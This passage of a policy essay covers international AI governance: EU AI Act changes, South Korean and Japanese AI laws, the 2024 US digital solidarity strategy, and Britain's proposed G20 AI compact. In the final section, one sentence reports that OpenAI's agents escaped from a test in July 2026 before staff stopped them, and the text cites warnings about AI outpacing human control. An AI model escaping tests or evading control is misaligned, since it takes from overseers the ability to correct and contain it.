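The new ban on sexual deepfakes is a simpler example of the same limit. The EU had to amend the Act because "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, had spread since 2024. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to publication, which is quick for an EU law, but the apps were already widely used when it was proposed.

### Whether other countries followed

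The Act has influenced other governments, but it has not become the roadmap that Lawfare's description mentions. In July 2025, the Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* still described the Act as a potential template. The foundation is an Indian think tank, and India had no comparable law.

South Korea is the clearest example of a country that borrowed from Europe. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU's, it focuses on high-risk uses, including hiring and loan decisions, which are classed as "high-impact" AI. Companies must manage risks, provide for human oversight and tell people when they are dealing with AI. Certain foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

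South Korea copied the structure of the EU AI Act, but its law is less strict. It has no list of banned practices, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. However, South Korea's duties for high-impact systems started almost two years before the similar European duties, because the Omnibus delayed the European ones.

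Japan chose not to follow the EU's approach, although the finished text of the AI Act was available to it. Its own AI law, passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to promote research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government's policies but face no penalties under the law if they don't, and the law has no high-risk category. Where AI causes harm, Japan relies on existing laws and guidance from ministries.

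The Brussels effect can also work through companies, as Benizri and Evers expected in 2023. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers foreign makers of general-purpose models. The effect is most likely for these models, because a developer that sells one model worldwide has good reason to do its safety testing and documentation only once. It is less likely for a credit-scoring tool, which a company can adapt to each country's law or not offer in Europe.

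## The May 2024 interview on American international digital policy

On May 13, 2024, Lawfare released Lostri's 44-minute interview with Adam Segal, *The U.S. International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy with Adam Segal* (2024). Segal was a senior advisor in the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. He was explaining a policy he had written, unlike the WilmerHale lawyers. The department had released the policy a week earlier.

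The episode page, credited to Lostri, Segal and Patja (2024), lists three subjects: how the strategy fitted with the Biden administration's other work on cybersecurity, what digital solidarity looks like in practice, and how to "future-proof" such initiatives. The page doesn't list AI and has no transcript, so the share of the interview that concerned AI is unknown. If the interview followed the strategy, AI was a small part of the conversation, because only one of the strategy's 23 "lines of effort" is mainly about AI. Most of the others concern communications networks, cybersecurity and diplomacy.

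Lostri had already discussed the strategy on May 9 as a guest on Rational Security, in Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues' *The "B- B-Roll" Edition* (2024), which billed the topic as "Digital Solid Parody". The programme often uses puns, so the phrase isn't clear evidence of scepticism, and the episode description doesn't include Lostri's opinion.

### What digital solidarity meant

Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, unveiled the U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco, according to CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*. In the strategy, digital solidarity means "a willingness to work together on shared goals", combined with mutual support and help for partners that lack expertise. One example is Costa Rica, where ransomware attacks had disrupted health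 care, tax collection and customs. The United States announced $25 million in aid and helped the country set up a centre to detect and respond to further attacks.

Segal told GovCIO Media & Research that the term was a "counter position" to digital sovereignty, an idea "that many authoritarian states are promoting". But in the strategy, the department also complained that some "close partners and allies" had embraced digital sovereignty. It promised to keep arguing against laws that require companies to store data locally, taxes on digital services, and fees for heavy use of telecom networks. European governments, whose cooperation the department most needed, had proposed or adopted several such measures.

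### AI in the strategy

The department wrote that narrow interests had often slowed agreement on other digital technologies, and that with AI "we will not have the luxury of time". It planned to build on several recent agreements, nearly all of them voluntary.

The process began in the United States, where seven leading AI companies made safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023 and eight more joined them that September. The G7 group of rich democracies, led by Japan, then expanded these commitments into an eleven-point international code of conduct. Under the code, developers are meant to look for risks before and after releasing a system, report publicly on its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and help people recognise AI-generated content, among other things. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the code. The department wanted more countries and companies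 to accept it.

The United States had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries including China, at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The declaration encourages developers of the most advanced AI to be open and accountable. The American and British AI safety institutes then agreed to work together on measuring and evaluating AI risks. The department hoped this would lead to a worldwide scientific consensus. That is a sensible place to start, since governments can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree how to test for them.

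The department was seeking support for a political declaration that covers all military uses of AI, while talks in Geneva under a UN weapons convention cover only autonomous weapons.

The department named the United Nations as one of several forums for discussing AI, but its detailed plans for the UN concerned cybersecurity. UN members had repeatedly endorsed voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. The department admitted that these norms "are not self-enforcing" and wanted a permanent forum, called the Programme of Action, to help countries put them into practice.

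Segal gave an example of the problem in January 2025, on the Hoover Institution's podcast *China Considered* (2025). China has accepted a norm against interfering with other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign got into such systems in the United States, apparently to prepare for a possible war. Segal said that China could argue it had been present on the systems without interfering. He noted that American officials called the campaign escalatory and dangerous but did not say it broke any norms. Principles for AI have the same weakness if governments agree on the wording but not on what would count as a breach.

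In September 2024 the United States signed a stronger agreement, the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The convention is binding on countries that ratify it, which the United States has not done.

### Who benefits from digital solidarity

Lostri also hosted the May 17, 2024 episode with Pablo Chavez, whom the strategy credits in a footnote with first promoting digital solidarity. *Toward Digital Solidarity* (Chavez, 2022) was mainly a response to France, which had created a "Trusted Cloud" label for cloud providers. To qualify, a provider had to keep its servers in France, and a company selling to the public sector or critical industries had to be European-owned.

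Chavez argued that such rules could hurt the European companies they were meant to help. A young software company can grow faster and more cheaply on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's infrastructure than by building its own. He cited a KPMG estimate that Europe's cloud market would be worth €560 billion by 2030, with roughly half in online software. European companies could earn much of this money even if they rented American computers. The argument applies to AI too, because few countries can afford to develop the most capable models alone.

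An obvious objection to digital solidarity is that it suits American companies. Chavez had led public policy work at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, and he wrote openly that access to the European market mattered to American cloud providers' finances and to the US tax base. The State Department praised companies for giving early warning of foreign rules that target American firms. These facts don't refute the argument for digital solidarity, but a French minister could reasonably ask why it so often meant dropping rules that American companies disliked.

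Segal answered on the Hoover podcast that the United States is better off when its allies' economies are innovative. He said it would not be great "if the top 10 AI companies are all American", and that he wanted France, Britain and Australia to have strong AI industries too. He was probably sincere. He had shown early drafts to partners in Singapore and Europe, and said they were mostly receptive. But the strategy gave allies little practical help in building rivals to the American AI companies. Its money went mainly to networks and cybersecurity, much of it in poorer countries.

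Chavez's answer was more practical. He proposed making it easy for customers to move their data and software between cloud providers, so that no country would be stuck with one supplier, and negotiating limits on American police access to European data. He accepted that governments need special rules for sensitive information, as long as they are necessary and proportionate.

Easy switching does less to address another European fear Chavez discussed, that American sanctions might cut European banks or other customers off from American cloud services. Something similar happened with AI in June 2026, when the export ban on two Anthropic models also covered citizens of allied countries. A customer who loses a model can switch only if another supplier offers a comparable one, and the other leading suppliers were also American. The ban gave European governments a better reason to pay for a domestic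 alternative, even a worse one.

The Biden administration's own controls were also hard to reconcile with solidarity. George Washington University's *What is Digital Solidarity?* (2024), a June 2024 event note, points out an apparent conflict with American restrictions on exports of chips and data. The conflict became clearer in January 2025, when the administration's diffusion rule limited sales of advanced chips even to some EU members, such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

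Critics also questioned whom the strategy left out. *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024) calls for a narrower technological competition, more attention to values than to particular countries, and a willingness to work with China on standards for new technology. Segal later conceded part of this, saying on the Hoover podcast that the administration should have started talking to China about cyber issues sooner.

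Neither Segal nor Chavez was likely to press these objections, but an opposing view did come up in Lostri's conversation with Chavez. According to Lawfare, they referred to an article by Arindrajit Basu that defends the language of digital sovereignty as a possible "tool of empowerment", though Lawfare doesn't say which of them brought it up.

### The second Trump administration

The State Department meant its priorities to last three to five years, but Trump returned to office eight months later. Nine days after his return, Segal predicted on the Hoover podcast that the new administration would drop both digital solidarity and the work on AI governance.

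He was right about AI governance. In February 2025, some sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. In June the administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

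The administration still wanted allies to use American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Biden's officials had also wanted partners to choose American or other trusted suppliers over Chinese ones, but they had offered shared rules and safety research too. Trump's programme was openly a sales effort, which made it harder to answer the objection that partners were being asked to serve American companies.

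Segal's comments to Lostri about future-proofing are not available in writing, but on the Hoover podcast he was more hopeful about two other parts of the strategy. Congress had created a fund for cyber and digital aid and given it $50 million, and Segal thought the new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, would want to use it. Other governments had taken on much of the work of an international coalition against ransomware, so it no longer relied as heavily on Washington. The AI work was much less secure because it rested largely on voluntary promises and on an executive order that Trump had already revoked.

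### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get an international agreement on AI through the G20, a group of major economies whose presidency it takes over in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Prime Minister had presented Britain as an honest broker for such a deal in September 2026. On November 30 he gave more detail to a committee of MPs. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), says the world may be approaching a point at which AI can improve itself without human direction. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful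 systems.

Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this resembles the G7 code, which also covers risk management, openness and incidents. The main difference is the emphasis on human control and independent checks. The guardrails are still too vague to settle a dispute. A company whose agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could claim that people had remained in control because staff eventually stopped them. A useful agreement would need to define how quickly staff must be able to intervene, what counts as an incident and who may inspect a developer.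 The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare Britain from rewriting its law to match the agreement, but it also means asking other governments to accept duties that Britain has not yet imposed on its own companies. The EU legislated first, so South Korea had a finished law to borrow from.

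The G20 includes China and Russia as well as the Western democracies, so the proposed compact would reach well beyond the partners digital solidarity was meant for. That makes agreement harder, but a deal on loss of control would achieve little if either of the two leading AI powers stayed out. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise concludes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

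The other members could adopt a text without the United States, as they did when it boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg. But most of the leading developers are American, and a G20 declaration would not bind them. Burnham is also approaching the companies directly. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his announcement, and he has offered developers independent evaluations by the AI Security Institute. If the US government stays out, Britain may have to settle for voluntary promises from companies, like those Biden obtained in July 2023.
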